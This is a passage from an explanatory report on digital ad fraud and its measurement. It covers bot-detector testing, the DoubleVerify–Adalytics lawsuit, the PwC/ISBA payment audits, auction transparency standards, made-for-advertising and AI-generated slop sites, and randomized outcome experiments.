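DoubleVerify's result is therefore compatible with a detector that misses one visit in 15. But a publisher that had analysed DoubleVerify's publisher tool on its own sites told AdExchanger that the tool labelled URLScan's crawler human 21% of the time. A detector with that miss rate would catch 43 in a row only about once in 25,000 attempts. The most likely explanation is that the two figures describe different products, since the publisher tool is separate from the check on delivered ads. DoubleVerify's result is also weaker evidence than a test it didn't know about, because the company did the lookup itself, on a list that had already been widely read.

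The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but visits from one crawler usually aren't. If a firm's copy of the bot list is broken on one website, the firm will miss the same crawler there month after month, as seems to have happened at *The Washington Post*. Visits from 300 copies of one bot to one page in an afternoon are closer to one case than to 300. A tester would do better to spread the visits over many sites, days and connections.

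The result also holds only for the kind of bot in the test. Catching HTTP Archive's crawler three hundred times would not show whether a detector could catch 3ve's infected home computers. Missing such an obvious bot is a reason to doubt how well a platform filters sophisticated ones, as a person in the bot-detection industry told AdExchanger, but it isn't proof. A firm can have a faulty list lookup and still have a good team analyzing malicious software. The Media Rating Council audits list lookup and the detection of sophisticated bots against different requirements.

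Tests also become less useful once they are published. After Adalytics published its report, any firm could add URLScan to its filters in a day, so a perfect score on URLScan would then mostly show that the firm knew about the report. Testers need new cases and need to keep them secret until the results are in.

### What the test cannot measure

Testing detectors with known bots can't measure how much fraud there is, because the tester decides how many bots to send. Dhar's result would have been the same whether bots made up 1% or 40% of the web's traffic.

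The equation for *r* can be solved for *p* using a measured catch rate, but the answer depends heavily on which test the rate comes from. Suppose again that a firm reports 1.2% invalid traffic and never flags people by mistake. If it catches 84% of bots, as Integral Ad Science's tool did with HTTP Archive's crawler, the true share is 1.4%. If it catches 23%, as the tool did with URLScan, the true share is 5.2%. Dhar's 17% gives 7.1%. Nobody knows which of these bots most resembles the ones that visit the campaign. The catch rates also come from different products and years.

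Counts of ads served to crawlers are no better as a measure of waste. Adalytics found that HTTP Archive's crawler had received five versions of an ad for healthcare.gov, the US government's health insurance site, about 139,000 times between 2022 and 2024. At $5 per thousand, those ads would have cost around $700, and Google may not have charged for them. The finding is evidence that ads reached an obvious bot for years, but we can learn very little from it about how much money the government lost.

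Such counts also don't show which platform filters bots best. AdExchanger reported that, in a group of ads served to bots in Google's data centres in October 2024, advertisers had bought 90% through Google's buying platform, 5.6% through The Trade Desk and 3.2% through Amazon's. A platform that buys more ads overall will also buy more of these. To compare the filters, a tester would need to know how many of the crawler's bid requests each platform received and how many it turned down.

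Tests with known bots also don't measure false alarms. A tool that labelled every visitor a bot would score 100% on all these tests and be useless. Measuring false alarms requires visitors known to be people, and they should include people who use VPNs, ad blockers and old phones, whom a detector is most likely to get wrong. By the same arithmetic, a tester would need about 3,000 volunteers, with no false alarms among them, to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Such a test costs far more than running a crawler, but publishers have good reason to want one, since they lose a sale when a filter blocks a person.

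### DoubleVerify's lawsuit

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in a US federal court in Maryland in 2025 for false advertising, defamation and several related wrongs. It mainly argued that Adalytics had left out detection after an ad is served, and so made readers believe that DoubleVerify's customers regularly pay for bots. Adalytics answered that it had written only about filtering before the bid, and had never stated or implied that DoubleVerify's customers were billed for particular ads.

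On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the claims proceed, dismissing only the claim that Adalytics had interfered with DoubleVerify's business relations, which DoubleVerify may revise and bring again, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. The ruling doesn't decide whether the study was accurate, because at this stage a judge has to accept the plaintiff's allegations as true and ask whether they would amount to a valid claim.

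The judge had some doubts about DoubleVerify's case, as the law professor Tushnet (2026) describes in *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*. DoubleVerify did not argue that most of the statements at issue were literally false. It accepted, for instance, that its pre-bid filter stops 99% of unwanted general invalid traffic, not all of it. Its defamation claim rests on what the report implied, and Maryland law sets a high bar for such claims. The judge also noted that DoubleVerify had not alleged that any material number of its customers buy ads without its filter, even though it blames some of the published examples on filters that were switched off.

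The report's sentence about invoices counted against Adalytics because a reader could fairly take it to include DoubleVerify's customers. So did the long list of caveats, which did not specifically disclaim the implication that DoubleVerify complained about. The judge also gave weight to the allegation that Adalytics had sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Legal questions aside, it is good practice for anyone testing a detector to send the firm the list of cases before publication, but only after the results are in, so that the firm can't prepare for the test. The firm can then look up each impression, as DoubleVerify eventually did.

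To win its false advertising claim, DoubleVerify will have to prove that Adalytics published the study to promote its own products, MediaPost reported. The judge said the study reads more like an analysis than a sales pitch.

As of late May 2026 the case was still at an early stage, and neither side had had to prove its account of the bills.

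## Tracing payments through the auction records

Payment records can sometimes resolve disputes like the one in DoubleVerify's lawsuit over whether advertisers paid for ads shown to bots. An advertiser's money may pass through an agency, a buying platform, a selling platform and a reseller or two before it reaches a publisher, and each company keeps its own record of the sale. An auditor can compare those records to see where they differ.

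To trace payments, the auditor needs log-level data, which has one line for each bid or impression. If the monthly totals are £75,000 on the buying platform and £60,000 on the selling platform, the auditor can't tell from them whether every sale lost a fifth of its value or a few sales lost everything.

### How the audit works

The auditor starts by asking both platforms for their logs. For each impression, the buying platform might record the time, website, ad and winning bid, while the selling platform might record the time, website, buyer and revenue. After converting both logs to one format, the auditor looks for pairs of lines that describe the same impression. This is easy if both platforms stored the same identifier for the auction. Otherwise the auditor has to compare details such as the time, site and price, which is harder because a busy website can sell several ads with the same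 details in one second. The match rate is the share of impressions in the buyer's records that the auditor can find in the seller's.

For each pair, the auditor compares the amounts. The accounting firm PwC did this for ISBA, the British advertisers' body, which published the average results (ISBA, 2020). Out of every £100 that advertisers spent, £7 went to agencies, £8 to buying platforms and £10 to other services on the buyer's side, such as verification and data. The remaining £75 should have reached the selling platforms, but their records showed only £60. Of that, the selling platforms kept £8, other technology on the seller's side took £1, and publishers received £51. The missing £15 became known as the "unknown delta".

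An unexplained gap isn't necessarily theft. ISBA's list of possible causes includes hidden fees, currency conversion, financing deals, price adjustments after the auction, companies reselling space to each other, and PwC's own estimates where data was missing. An auditor can rule some of these out. For example, applying the day's exchange rate to each line shows how much of the gap comes from currency conversion.

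These records also show whether platforms charge what their contracts allow. Selling platforms' fees averaged about 14% of publishers' revenue in the data and about 12% in the contracts, though ISBA noted that later corrections might remove the difference. Publishers rarely used their right to audit the platforms, so few would have known about any overcharging.

### The 2020 study

The study had unusually favourable conditions. Fifteen large advertisers, including Unilever and Tesco, helped fund it, and 12 publishers, including *The Guardian*, volunteered their revenue data. PwC still needed more than a year to get the records, and the study took nine months longer than planned.

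Much of the delay came from getting permission. Some selling platforms would not release data about an advertiser's purchases until the buying platform agreed, and PwC sometimes had to ask four companies to approve one set of data for one part of one route. Nearly 300 routes connected the 15 advertisers to the 12 publishers.

When the records arrived, they were hard to compare. Some platforms kept only totals. One platform recorded a time as 1581900137000, a count of milliseconds since 1970, which is 42 minutes past midnight on 17 February 2020 in London but still 16 February in New York. Another wrote a date as "11.01.20", which could mean 11 January or 1 November. Revenue fields had names such as "net_revenue" and "Seller_revenue_CPM". The second is presumably a price per thousand impressions, so an auditor who read it as a price per impression would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

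Between 1 January and 20 March 2020, the advertisers bought 267 million impressions from the participating publishers. PwC matched 31 million of them, or 12%. The unexplained 15% of spending applies only to the matched impressions. PwC later changed its method and restated the unexplained share as 17% and the publishers' share as 57%.

The unexplained share also varied widely by route, from 0% to 86%, with most routes between 2% and 23%. An advertiser would learn more from a list of the worst routes than from the average.

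Most press coverage was about the missing 15%. Sam Tomlinson, who led the study for PwC, argued in *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the real story was how hard it had been to get usable data. He had a point, since PwC couldn't tell what happened to the money for the 88% of impressions it failed to match.

### The second study

PwC repeated the exercise with 11 advertisers and 10 publishers, and ISBA announced the results in January 2023. This time PwC matched 58% of impressions. Publishers received 65% of the spending on them, and PwC could not explain 3%. ISBA's *Second Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* compares the 3% with the original 15%, but the comparable 2020 figure is 17%.

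The biggest practical change in the second study was that every platform supplied log-level data. In 2022 a group of trade bodies had also published a standard list of data fields and a standard permission letter for audits. The study took nine months, half as long as the first, according to AOP's *ISBA's second study of programmatic supply chain finds significant increases* (2023), an announcement from the British online publishers' association. PwC thinks a routine audit should take five months. Some selling platforms still insisted on separate permission from the buying platforms.

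It is less clear how much of the fall from 17% to 3% came from more honest or efficient trading. PwC's staff helped the platforms filter and transfer the data, and AOP attributes much of the reduction to that work. If so, some of the money may have seemed missing in 2020 only because records were badly kept. *'Unknown delta'* (Birmingham, 2023) quotes an ISBA spokesperson who said the low average was possible only because of PwC's "excessive support" and did not expect the rest of the market to match it.

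Advertisers had also moved money into private sales among invited bidders, where less than 1% of spending was unexplained, compared with 3% in the open market. Eric Franchi, an investor in advertising technology, thought this shift alone could account for a change of ten percentage points.

Access to the records could still cause a dispute in 2026. In March the advertising group Publicis said that The Trade Desk had failed an audit, and stopped recommending the platform to clients. The Trade Desk denied failing and said that Publicis had asked for data covered by confidentiality agreements with other customers and partners, according to Marketing-Interactive's *The Trade Desk denies audit failure as Publicis warns clients against platform*. Campaign Asia's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits 'have not identified any issues'* reports the company's claim that reviews by Omnicom, a rival of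 Publicis, had found no problems. Omnicom declined to comment. Publicis and Omnicom could both be right, because their contracts and settings may differ. Publicis and The Trade Desk resolved their dispute in June, according to MediaPost's *Publicis, The Trade Desk Resolve Months-Long Dispute* (2026).

### Where the 96% comes from

After the second study, the trade press also reported that the industry could not trace 96% of impressions from end to end, which seems to contradict the 58%. The 96% comes from the ad fraud consultant Augustine Fou. Birmingham explains that Fou divided the 61 million impressions PwC matched by all 1.3 billion in the study. That gives 4.7% matched, so "95%" untraced would have been closer.

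If 61 million is 58% of the impressions PwC tried to match, it tried to match about 105 million. The other 1.2 billion were presumably on the websites of publishers outside the study, whose sales records PwC didn't have. Similarly, in the first study, only 19% of the advertisers' impressions went to participating publishers.

So PwC did not try to match 1.3 billion impressions and fail on 96% of them. But Fou's figure is the better answer for an advertiser who wants to know how much of its spending anyone has traced. In 2020 the advertisers each ran ads on an average of 40,524 websites, and the owner of a fake news site is more likely to be among those than among a dozen well-known publishers.

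### What the unmatched impressions could hide

An audit of matched impressions can't say what happened to the others, but it does set limits. Suppose every impression costs the same. If the auditor matches a share *m* of impressions and can't explain a share *u* of the money spent on them, then the unexplained share of all spending is at least

*mu*

because the unmatched impressions might all be in perfect order. It is at most

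*mu* + (1 − *m*)

because every penny spent on them might be unexplained. For the second study, *mu* is 0.58 × 0.03, or 1.7%, and the upper limit is 1.7% + 42%, or about 44%.

| Study | Matched | Unexplained among matched | Lowest possible for the whole | Highest possible for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, restated | 12% | 17% | 2% | 90% |
| Second study | 58% | 3% | 2% | 44% |
| Second study, counting all 1.3 billion impressions | 4.7% | 3% | 0.1% | 95% |

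The extremes are unlikely, but without some assumption about the unmatched impressions, the two studies can't show that the unexplained share fell. The gap between the lower and upper limits is 1 − *m*, so only a higher match rate can narrow it. With 3% unexplained among the matched impressions, PwC would have had to match about 93% of impressions to be sure that less than 10% of all spending was unexplained.

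Auditors usually assume that the unmatched impressions resemble the matched ones. This is fair when lines failed to match for reasons unrelated to the money. If a selling platform lost a week of logs when a disk failed, auditors have no reason to think its fees were different that week.

The assumption is much riskier when the same cause could prevent a match and hide the money. A reseller, for example, may give an impression a new identifier and also take a cut. Impressions that passed through the most middlemen would then be the hardest to match and have the largest gaps. Similarly, if the quiz site's owner passed off its ad space as *The Guardian*'s, the buyer's records would list a *Guardian* impression that was missing from the newspaper's sales records. PwC blamed the 2020 matching failures on low data quality, which is probably right for most of them, but forged impressions would also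 have failed to match.

AOP says that in the second study, unlike the first, there was "good reason to believe" that the unmatched impressions would give similar results. That is more plausible once every platform has supplied detailed logs, but AOP doesn't give its evidence in the announcement.

An auditor can partly check whether unmatched impressions resemble matched ones, because the buyer's records cover both. Suppose a buyer has 700,000 impressions from one selling platform and 300,000 from another. The auditor matches 80% of the impressions from the first platform and can't explain 2% of the money spent on those matches. For the second platform, the auditor matches only 10% and can't explain 20% of the money. Overall, the auditor has matched 59% of the impressions and found 2.9% of the money unexplained, almost the same as PwC's result. But if the unmatched impressions on each platform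 resemble the matched ones on that platform, the true figure is 7.4%. The second platform has little effect on the 2.9% figure because so few of its impressions matched.

The auditor could also pick 300 unmatched impressions at random and trace them by hand. If the payments for all 300 were in order, the same arithmetic as in a bot test would put the share of unmatched impressions with a problem below about 1%. This would take many phone calls, but far less work than raising the match rate to 93%.

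### False records that agree

Even if every record matched and nothing were left unexplained, the audit would not show that the advertiser got what it paid for. Suppose the quiz site's owner uses a shared account to sell the site's ad space under the name Harbour News. The selling platform copies the false name from the request into its log, and the buying platform copies it into its own. When the auditor compares the logs, the site, account and price all agree.

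The buyer's and seller's logs for Gannett's misnamed pages could both list the wrong newspaper and still agree on the price. A bot's visit to a real newspaper's page also leaves matching records, and so does a silent video sold as one with sound. ISBA said its 2020 study did not address money lost to fraud.

The number of matching records therefore matters less than where each company got its information. In the quiz site example, Harbour News's own ad server would expose the forgery, because it counts only the ads it served. Code in the visitor's browser could also expose it. To catch the bot, the auditor would need evidence about the visitor, which the newspaper's server may not have.

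The problem is worse when one company runs the auction and keeps all the records. On 31 August 2026 the US consumer protection regulator, the FTC, and 22 states sued Amazon over its auctions for ads in search results. Amazon had told advertisers that a winner paid one cent more than the next bid. According to the complaint, Amazon began in 2019 to raise prices with a hidden surcharge, which one internal document described as an "invented auction participant". An advertiser that bid $2 against a rival's $1.20 would expect to pay $1.21. If Amazon added an imaginary bid of $1.99, the advertiser would pay its full $2. The FTC alleges that by 2024 winners of the main type of ad paid their own bid about 80% of the time, compared with 30–40% in 2021. According to TechSpot, Amazon disputes this and says the FTC misunderstands how advertisers make decisions.

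If the allegation is true, an auditor comparing Amazon's invoices with Amazon's logs would have found $2 in both. An advertiser could have learned more from an experiment, such as bidding $2 on randomly chosen days and $1.80 on the rest. In a genuine second-price auction against a rival bidding $1.20, either bid would cost the advertiser $1.21. Across many genuine auctions, the average price would still fall a little with the lower bid, because it would lose some of the most expensive ones. But the more closely the price followed the bid, the stronger the sign that the advertiser was bidding against itself.

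### The 2026 auction standards

In January 2026 the Media Rating Council published the *MRC Digital Advertising Auction Transparency Standards*, which set out what companies that run ad auctions should tell their customers. The standards cover both real-time bidding and "closed-loop" auctions, such as Amazon's, where one platform handles every step. Most of the money spent in ad auctions now goes through closed-loop ones.

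A closed-loop platform has to disclose:

- the type of auction, and how it turns a winning bid into a price
- any reserve price, both before and after the auction, with the same minimum for every buyer
- what besides the bid decides the winner, such as a score for the ad's relevance, and how much each factor counts
- material changes to the rules, in advance, with an estimate of their effect on bidders.

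The surcharge that the FTC describes would break several of these rules. Platforms don't have to publish their exact algorithms, but the Council still requires those that run auctions with machine-learning models to list the factors that most affected an ad's price and placement, and to document each model's training data, known limitations and current weights for different goals. The Council reasons that a losing bidder needs to know whether its ad was poor or the platform's software had a bug, and can't tell from the results alone.

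All auction companies must report what each customer paid and how they arrived at the price, normally within 24 to 48 hours and in a form that software can read. The Council wants one line per transaction "where feasible", but it also allows samples and campaign totals to keep costs down. Samples could make an audit much harder. If a buying platform and a selling platform each keep their own random 1% of lines, only one impression in 10,000 will be in both sets, which leaves about 27,000 out of 267 million to compare. The platforms could avoid this by keeping the same 1%, for instance every auction whose identifier ends in the same two digits.

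For real-time bidding, the Council wants sellers to include a transaction identifier in each bid request, which would remove much of the guesswork in matching. But sellers only have to do this if buying platforms agree to submit several bids for an impression when it makes sense, instead of just their best one. Buying platforms only have to submit several bids if the requests contain the identifiers, so each side can comply by waiting for the other.

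Buying platforms also have to look up sellers in ads.txt and the exchanges' files, and tell customers how many chains were wrong or undeclared. This lookup would still miss a case like Gannett's. A verification firm could catch such a case, but only with the data the buyer received. The Council "strongly" encourages companies to share that data but doesn't require it.

The standards' requirements are conditions for the Council's accreditation, which is voluntary. MediaPost's *An Industry Push For Ad Auction Transparency Standards*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Amazon and Meta joined the group that worked on the standards and that Google declined to join.

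In the US antitrust case over Google's advertising technology, the court ordered the company to share bid data, connect its exchange and its ad server for publishers to Prebid (an open-source system for collecting bids), and accept a technical monitor for six years, according to Rijo (2026) in *Unsealed ruling orders Google to open AdX and DFP to Prebid*.

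## Judging results when the quality scores look clean

An auditor can trace every payment to the right publisher and still not know whether the ads helped the advertiser. Most advertisers don't run experiments to find out. They rely on scores, such as the share of ads that reached people or appeared on screen, and some sellers have learned to get excellent scores for nearly worthless ad space.

### What buyers ask for

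In autumn 2023 the Association of National Advertisers (ANA), a US trade body, asked members to rate from 1 to 5 the importance of various measures in automated campaigns. Brand safety, which means keeping ads off unsuitable pages, scored highest at 4.61. Viewability, the share of measured ads that appeared on screen, scored 4.41, and invalid traffic scored 4.19. Incrementality, the extra sales the ads caused, scored only about 3.7 (ANA, *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study*, 2023).

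Advertisers have some good reasons to rely on quality scores. Verification firms can score most ads soon after they run, while a sale may come weeks later in a shop that the advertiser doesn't own. A bad score is also a useful warning, because an ad that only a bot loaded won't sell anything. A good score is weaker evidence, because the usual standard counts a banner as viewable once half of it has been on screen for one second, whether or not anyone looked at it.

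Buyers also want low prices. Kroll, an investigations firm that interviewed people in the trade for the ANA, found that agencies' performance payments often depend on how much they save the client. One consultant told Kroll they would cut a selling platform that was 20% more expensive without a clear reason. A seller could therefore do well with cheap ad space that appeared briefly on real people's screens.

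### Made-for-advertising sites

A made-for-advertising site buys visitors and tries to show them enough ads to make a profit. Suppose the owner pays five cents for each click on a sensational headline on a social network. At $2 per thousand impressions, a visitor who loads five ads brings in one cent, so the owner loses four cents. If the story is a slideshow that loads 150 ads, the same visitor brings in 30 cents before the middlemen take their share.

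In September 2023 the ANA, ISBA and two other trade bodies agreed to define made-for-advertising sites by some combination of crowded pages, rapidly reloading ads, a high share of paid-for visitors, generic articles and templated designs. The www3 pages at *Forbes* had several of these features. Many made-for-advertising sites also remove ads for visitors who type in the address, and *Forbes* in effect did the same by sending those visitors to its normal site.

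The sites' visitors are mostly real and the ads appear on screen, so the usual checks find little wrong. In the ANA's study, the sites had good viewability and about as much invalid traffic as other sites, and their ad space cost 25% less. Damon Reeve, who runs the British publisher alliance Ozone, told Digiday that the sites were designed to do well on the measures advertisers value.

The sites do worse on sales. Jounce Media, a research firm that helped with the definition, found that their ads were at least 50% less likely than the internet average to get credit for a sale. Even that result may overstate how many sales the ads cause. Advertisers usually give credit to ads that the buyer saw before buying, so a site that shows a huge number of ads will get credit for some sales that would have happened anyway.

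Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members' ads* (2024) reported that one article served a single person 2,117 ads for the tax preparer H&R Block in less than an hour, or about one every 1.7 seconds. A bot detector could correctly label all of those impressions as human traffic.

### From 21% of impressions to 1.1% of spending

For its 2023 study, the ANA analysed $123 million of spending by 21 advertisers between September 2022 and January 2023. It compared the websites in a subset of the records with a list of 4,500 made-for-advertising sites from the website-rating company DeepSee. The listed sites accounted for 21% of impressions and 15% of spending. Their share of each advertiser's spending ranged from 0.13% to 42%.

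A year later, ANA members were spending far less on such sites, according to AdExchanger's *The ANA Says Advertisers Are Spending Way Less On MFA*. The association now publishes quarterly figures, and its *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026) put the sites' share of spending at 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.4–0.6% during 2025.

The 21% and 1.1% shares can't be compared directly, because the first counts ads and the second counts money. The 2023 figure to compare with 1.1% is 15%, but even that comparison is uneven. The benchmark starts with a dollar and subtracts platform fees, invalid traffic, ads that the verification firm couldn't measure and ads that weren't on screen before it subtracts made-for-advertising sites. In early 2026 about 44 cents were left before that last step, and 1.1 of those cents, or 2.5%, went to such sites.

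The benchmark also includes television apps, where the ANA says such sites don't exist. Excluding television would raise the share again, but probably not by much. In the third quarter of 2025, it raised the figure from 0.5% to 0.7%, according to the ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025). The fall since 2023 is therefore large even after these corrections, at least for sites on DeepSee's list, though new sites count as clean until they are listed.

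The rise in early 2026 is harder to interpret because the number of advertisers supplying data almost doubled that quarter, from 35 to 66. The new ones may already have been buying more of this ad space than the others.

### Mass-produced AI content

AI has made it much cheaper to fill such sites. In July 2026, the Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG, 2026) published an analysis with the ANA and the technology company Fiducia of "AI slop", their term for low-value pages mass-produced, mainly with AI, to earn ad money. A page doesn't count as slop merely because AI helped to write it, so automated sports scores, for example, are excluded.

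The analysts made two estimates of slop's share of spending on the open web. DeepSee classified whole websites, covering $34 million of spending, and estimated 2.4%. Another company, Mobian, evaluated pages as they appeared in a browser, with people checking the ones it flagged, and estimated 1.3%, with a 99% confidence interval of 0.98% to 1.56%. DeepSee's figure is well outside that interval, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The two methods probably differ in what they count.

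On the usual scores, slop did better than the clean supply:

| Measure | AI slop | Clean supply |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid traffic | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Viewability | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| Cost per thousand ads that passed the quality tests | $7.08 | $6.15 |

On these averages, an advertiser that favoured the sites with the least invalid traffic and the best viewability would shift its money towards slop and pay 15% more for each ad that passed. In 2023 the low price of made-for-advertising space was a clue, but a buyer looking for suspiciously cheap ads would miss slop.

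Slop sites attract fewer bots than genuine sites, possibly because search engines and other companies send their crawlers mainly to well-known sites. Another possible reason is that the owners of slop sites buy many of their visits from social networks, where most of the people clicking are real.

The design of the sites was a better clue. About 30% of the slop sites used a template, compared with 1.2% of clean ones, and the analysts suggested treating high scores on a templated site as a warning. This clue may stop working, since AI can also produce varied designs cheaply. Mike Zaneis, the chief executive of TAG, compared slop to a fake Hermès bag that looks real at first glance.

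TAG describes the amount of slop as comparable to the benchmark's 1.1% for made-for-advertising sites, but the numbers don't fit together well. TAG also reports that 88% of slop is on made-for-advertising sites. On the lower estimate of slop, that share would be about 1.1% of spending, so practically every made-for-advertising site would be a slop site. On the higher estimate, it would be 2.1%, more than the whole category. The percentages presumably have different bases, because the slop study covers only the open web and the benchmark subtracts other losses first.

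Advertisers also varied widely around the average, spending from 0.11% to 13.84% of their money on slop. Well-known publishers had almost none, while about one impression in 27 on unknown websites was slop.

### What an invalid-traffic rate of 0.1% could mean

In the second quarter of 2026 invalid traffic took only 0.1% of spending in the benchmark, as ANA (2026) reported in August. In the 2023 study it took 0.69%. The low figure has several possible explanations, and more than one could be true:

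| Explanation | How an advertiser could check |
|---|---|
| Few bots visit the sites where these advertisers buy | Switch off the filter for a random sample of purchases and see whether the rate stays low |
| Filters stop most bots before the bid | Run the same test and see whether the rate jumps |
| The detector misses most bots | Send it known bots, or have a second firm measure the same ads |
| Cheats now use real visitors and worthless pages | Look at a random sample of pages, and test whether the ads add sales |
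| The participants are unusually careful | Compare them with advertisers outside the benchmark |

The second explanation is certainly part of the answer. The ANA's 2023 study describes filters at the publisher, the selling platform and the buying platform, and often another that the advertiser pays for. The published rate includes only what got through all of them.

An advertiser could measure the last filter's effect by switching it off for a random 1% of its purchases. If invalid traffic in that group rose from 0.1% to 2%, the filter would be removing most of the invalid traffic the detector can identify. If it hardly rose, there might be few bots to stop, or the filter and the detector might miss the same ones. A test with known bots could show which explanation is right.

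A second verification firm could help estimate how many bots the first one misses. Suppose both measure the same million ads. The first flags 1,000, the second flags 1,200, and both flag 300 of the same ads. The first firm therefore caught a quarter of the bots the second found. If it also caught a quarter of all bots, there were about 4,000 of them, or 0.4% of the ads. The estimate assumes that every flag is correct and that the firms make their mistakes independently. If they rely on the same lists to identify bots, they will miss the same ones and the estimate will be too low.

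A low rate of invalid traffic is a poor guide to how well an advertiser buys. The benchmark splits its participants into a better and a worse half by the share of their spending that goes to ads that pass all its quality tests. In early 2026, invalid traffic accounted for 0.5% of the better half's spending and 0.2% of the worse half's.

The bigger losses were in ads whose viewability the verification firms couldn't measure. In the second quarter the worse half spent 22.7% of its money on these ads, compared with 10.4% for the better half. Such ads aren't necessarily bad, but a seller with something to hide has a reason to prefer space that nobody can measure.

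### Who takes part in the benchmark

Companies volunteer for the benchmark, and many never make it into the data. Of the 67 companies interested in the 2023 study, 46 dropped out because of legal and other obstacles to getting their records. In early 2026, 86 advertisers had asked their suppliers for data, and 66 had received both the data and permission to use it. The advertisers in the data therefore probably have better contracts and more staff who care about fraud than the average company.

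The ANA expected the 2023 participants to have less invalid traffic than other advertisers. It found invalid traffic in 0.78% of impressions, while the Media Rating Council said that larger verification firms usually saw 1–3% after the bid. A small poll of 29 participants and members of an ANA council gave an average of about 2%, and the respondents were probably well informed too.

The gap seems wider for made-for-advertising sites. According to EMARKETER's *The made for advertising problem is here to stay*, they took 10%, 13% and 11% of automated ad spending across the open web in the first three quarters of 2024. The benchmark's 0.4–0.6% is from the following year and has a different base, so the two aren't strictly comparable. But a twentyfold difference is hard to explain by method alone, so the benchmark is best read as showing what attentive advertisers can achieve.

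Even attentive advertisers can be wrong about their exposure to made-for-advertising sites. In January 2024, Adalytics found ads on these sites from 16 of the 17 publicly named participants in the 2023 study, after many companies had announced that they were blocking the sites. The finding doesn't show how many ads got through. While helping a Fortune 500 company whose head of media believed its exposure was minimal, Adalytics found that the company had spent more than $10 million on such sites. That total included spending on social media and retailers' ad networks as well as in automated auctions.

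The benchmark can't show whether participants are selling more. In its August 2026 release, the ANA gave the consumer goods company Kimberly-Clark as an example of good results, reporting a 31.4% cut in the cost of an ad that passes the tests and 45.7% more such ads per dollar. These are the same improvement stated in two ways, since 1 divided by 0.686 is about 1.457. Neither figure measures sales, and slop can pass most of the tests.

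### Stopping the ads to see what changes

In an outcome test, the advertiser stops or changes its ads for one group and compares that group's purchases with everyone else's. Bots, silent videos and overcrowded slideshows should all do badly because they are unlikely to sell much. The advertiser doesn't have to work out beforehand how a seller might be cheating.

The best-known example comes from search advertising, where advertisers compete for people's searches rather than for space on a publisher's site. eBay stopped its ads on Google's results pages in a sample of cities and kept them running in others. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2020) reports a return of minus 63%, meaning eBay got back about 37 cents for each dollar it spent. When the ads disappeared, people clicked on eBay's ordinary search results, which were free.

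The ads reached real people who were interested in eBay, so they would have scored well on almost any quality measure, but most of those people would have visited the site anyway. Fraud had nothing to do with this result. An outcome test can therefore reveal waste that no bot detector would find, but it doesn't identify the cause.

The eBay result doesn't apply to every company either. When the car site Edmunds stopped buying ads on searches for its own name, it lost half the visitors the ads had brought, because its unpaid search results ranked lower than eBay's. Most other online retailers also differed from eBay because a competitor could buy the ad space they gave up.

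A comparison group is essential because advertisers and platforms don't choose their audiences at random. A platform that earns money from clicks will show an ad to the people most likely to click, and a car dealer will advertise just before a holiday weekend. People who see the ads will therefore buy more than people who don't, even if the ads have no effect. If a computer randomly picks which people or cities get the ads, the two groups should differ on average only in the ads.

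To run such tests, some advertisers have to pay for public service announcements to fill the spaces where the comparison group would have seen their ads. Google found a cheaper way, which researchers call "ghost ads". Its system records when a person in the comparison group would have been shown the advertiser's ad and lets another company's ad run instead. Gordon and colleagues report that this cut the cost of experiments to about a tenth, and that one review covered 432 of them.

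### Small effects in noisy sales

Outcome tests often fail to give a clear answer because ads have a small effect on sales compared with everything else that influences them. Lewis and Rao, two economists whose work Gordon and colleagues review, reported 25 experiments with display ads, each with at least 500,000 people. The confidence interval for the return on the ads was more than 100 percentage points wide in most of the experiments and more than 50 points wide in all of them. An advertiser might learn only that its return was somewhere between a heavy loss and a large profit.

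Suppose a shop runs a test on a million people, half of whom see its ads. Most people buy nothing during the campaign and a few spend hundreds of dollars, so the standard deviation of spending is $70 per person. The ads cost 10 cents per person and the shop makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, so the ads have to add 20 cents of sales per person to break even.

The standard error of the difference between the groups is

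70 × √(1/500,000 + 1/500,000) = $0.14

The 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 27 cents either side of the result. If the ads break even exactly, the test will typically show extra sales of about 20 cents, give or take 27, which doesn't rule out zero extra sales. As a return on the ads, the interval runs from about −137% to +137%. To narrow that to plus or minus 10%, the shop would need about 190 times as many people, or 190 million.

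Noise in sales data makes it almost impossible to detect the harm from a small part of the budget. If 1.1% of a campaign's budget goes to made-for-advertising sites, removing them will change total sales by far less than the test can measure. An advertiser that wants to know whether these sites work could run a separate campaign on them alone and randomly withhold the ads from some visitors. That test would still need a very large number of people.

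Advertisers can get clearer, quicker answers by counting something more common than purchases, such as visits to their own website, but such measures also tend to be easier to cheat. A bot can visit a website and click on things there, just as the SlopAds apps clicked on ads. Purchases are much harder to fake profitably because someone has to pay for the product.

### Chase and General Motors

Big advertisers have also cut the number of sites they advertise on and noticed no harm. In 2017 the bank JPMorgan Chase went from advertising on 400,000 sites a month to between 5,000 and 10,000. Its performance measures didn't get worse, and the price of its ads hardly changed. In 2018 General Motors found its ads on more than 800,000 websites and apps, tried approved lists of 15,000 and 4,000, and saw no loss of performance with either.

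The ANA cites both cases in favour of short lists, but its accounts don't describe a randomly chosen comparison group or identify the performance measures. If those were clicks or viewability, a made-for-advertising site could have done well too. General Motors had already been showing 99% of its ads on 28,000 sites, so dropping the other 770,000 or so sites affected only 1% of its ads. That would be unlikely to change sales visibly, even if the ads on those sites had been excellent.

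The companies still had good reasons to cut their lists. A few thousand sites are much easier to check than 400,000, so forged and slop sites are harder to hide. In the ANA's 2023 study, 3,000 sites supplied 86% of the impressions, which suggests that a shorter list needn't reduce reach much. The ANA suggests keeping about 5% of a campaign in the open market to find good new sites.

Advertisers don't always run their own tests after hearing about another company's. After the press covered eBay's results, 11% of firms in a similar position on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, stopped advertising on searches for their own names. Gordon and colleagues report that the use of experiments hardly changed and was unrelated to how much effect each firm's ads had.

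## Who pays the checkers and who bears the losses

Advertisers that can't afford large experiments rely on other companies to find bots. Most of those companies earn a fee on every ad, whether a person or a bot loads it.

### A campaign with 2% bots

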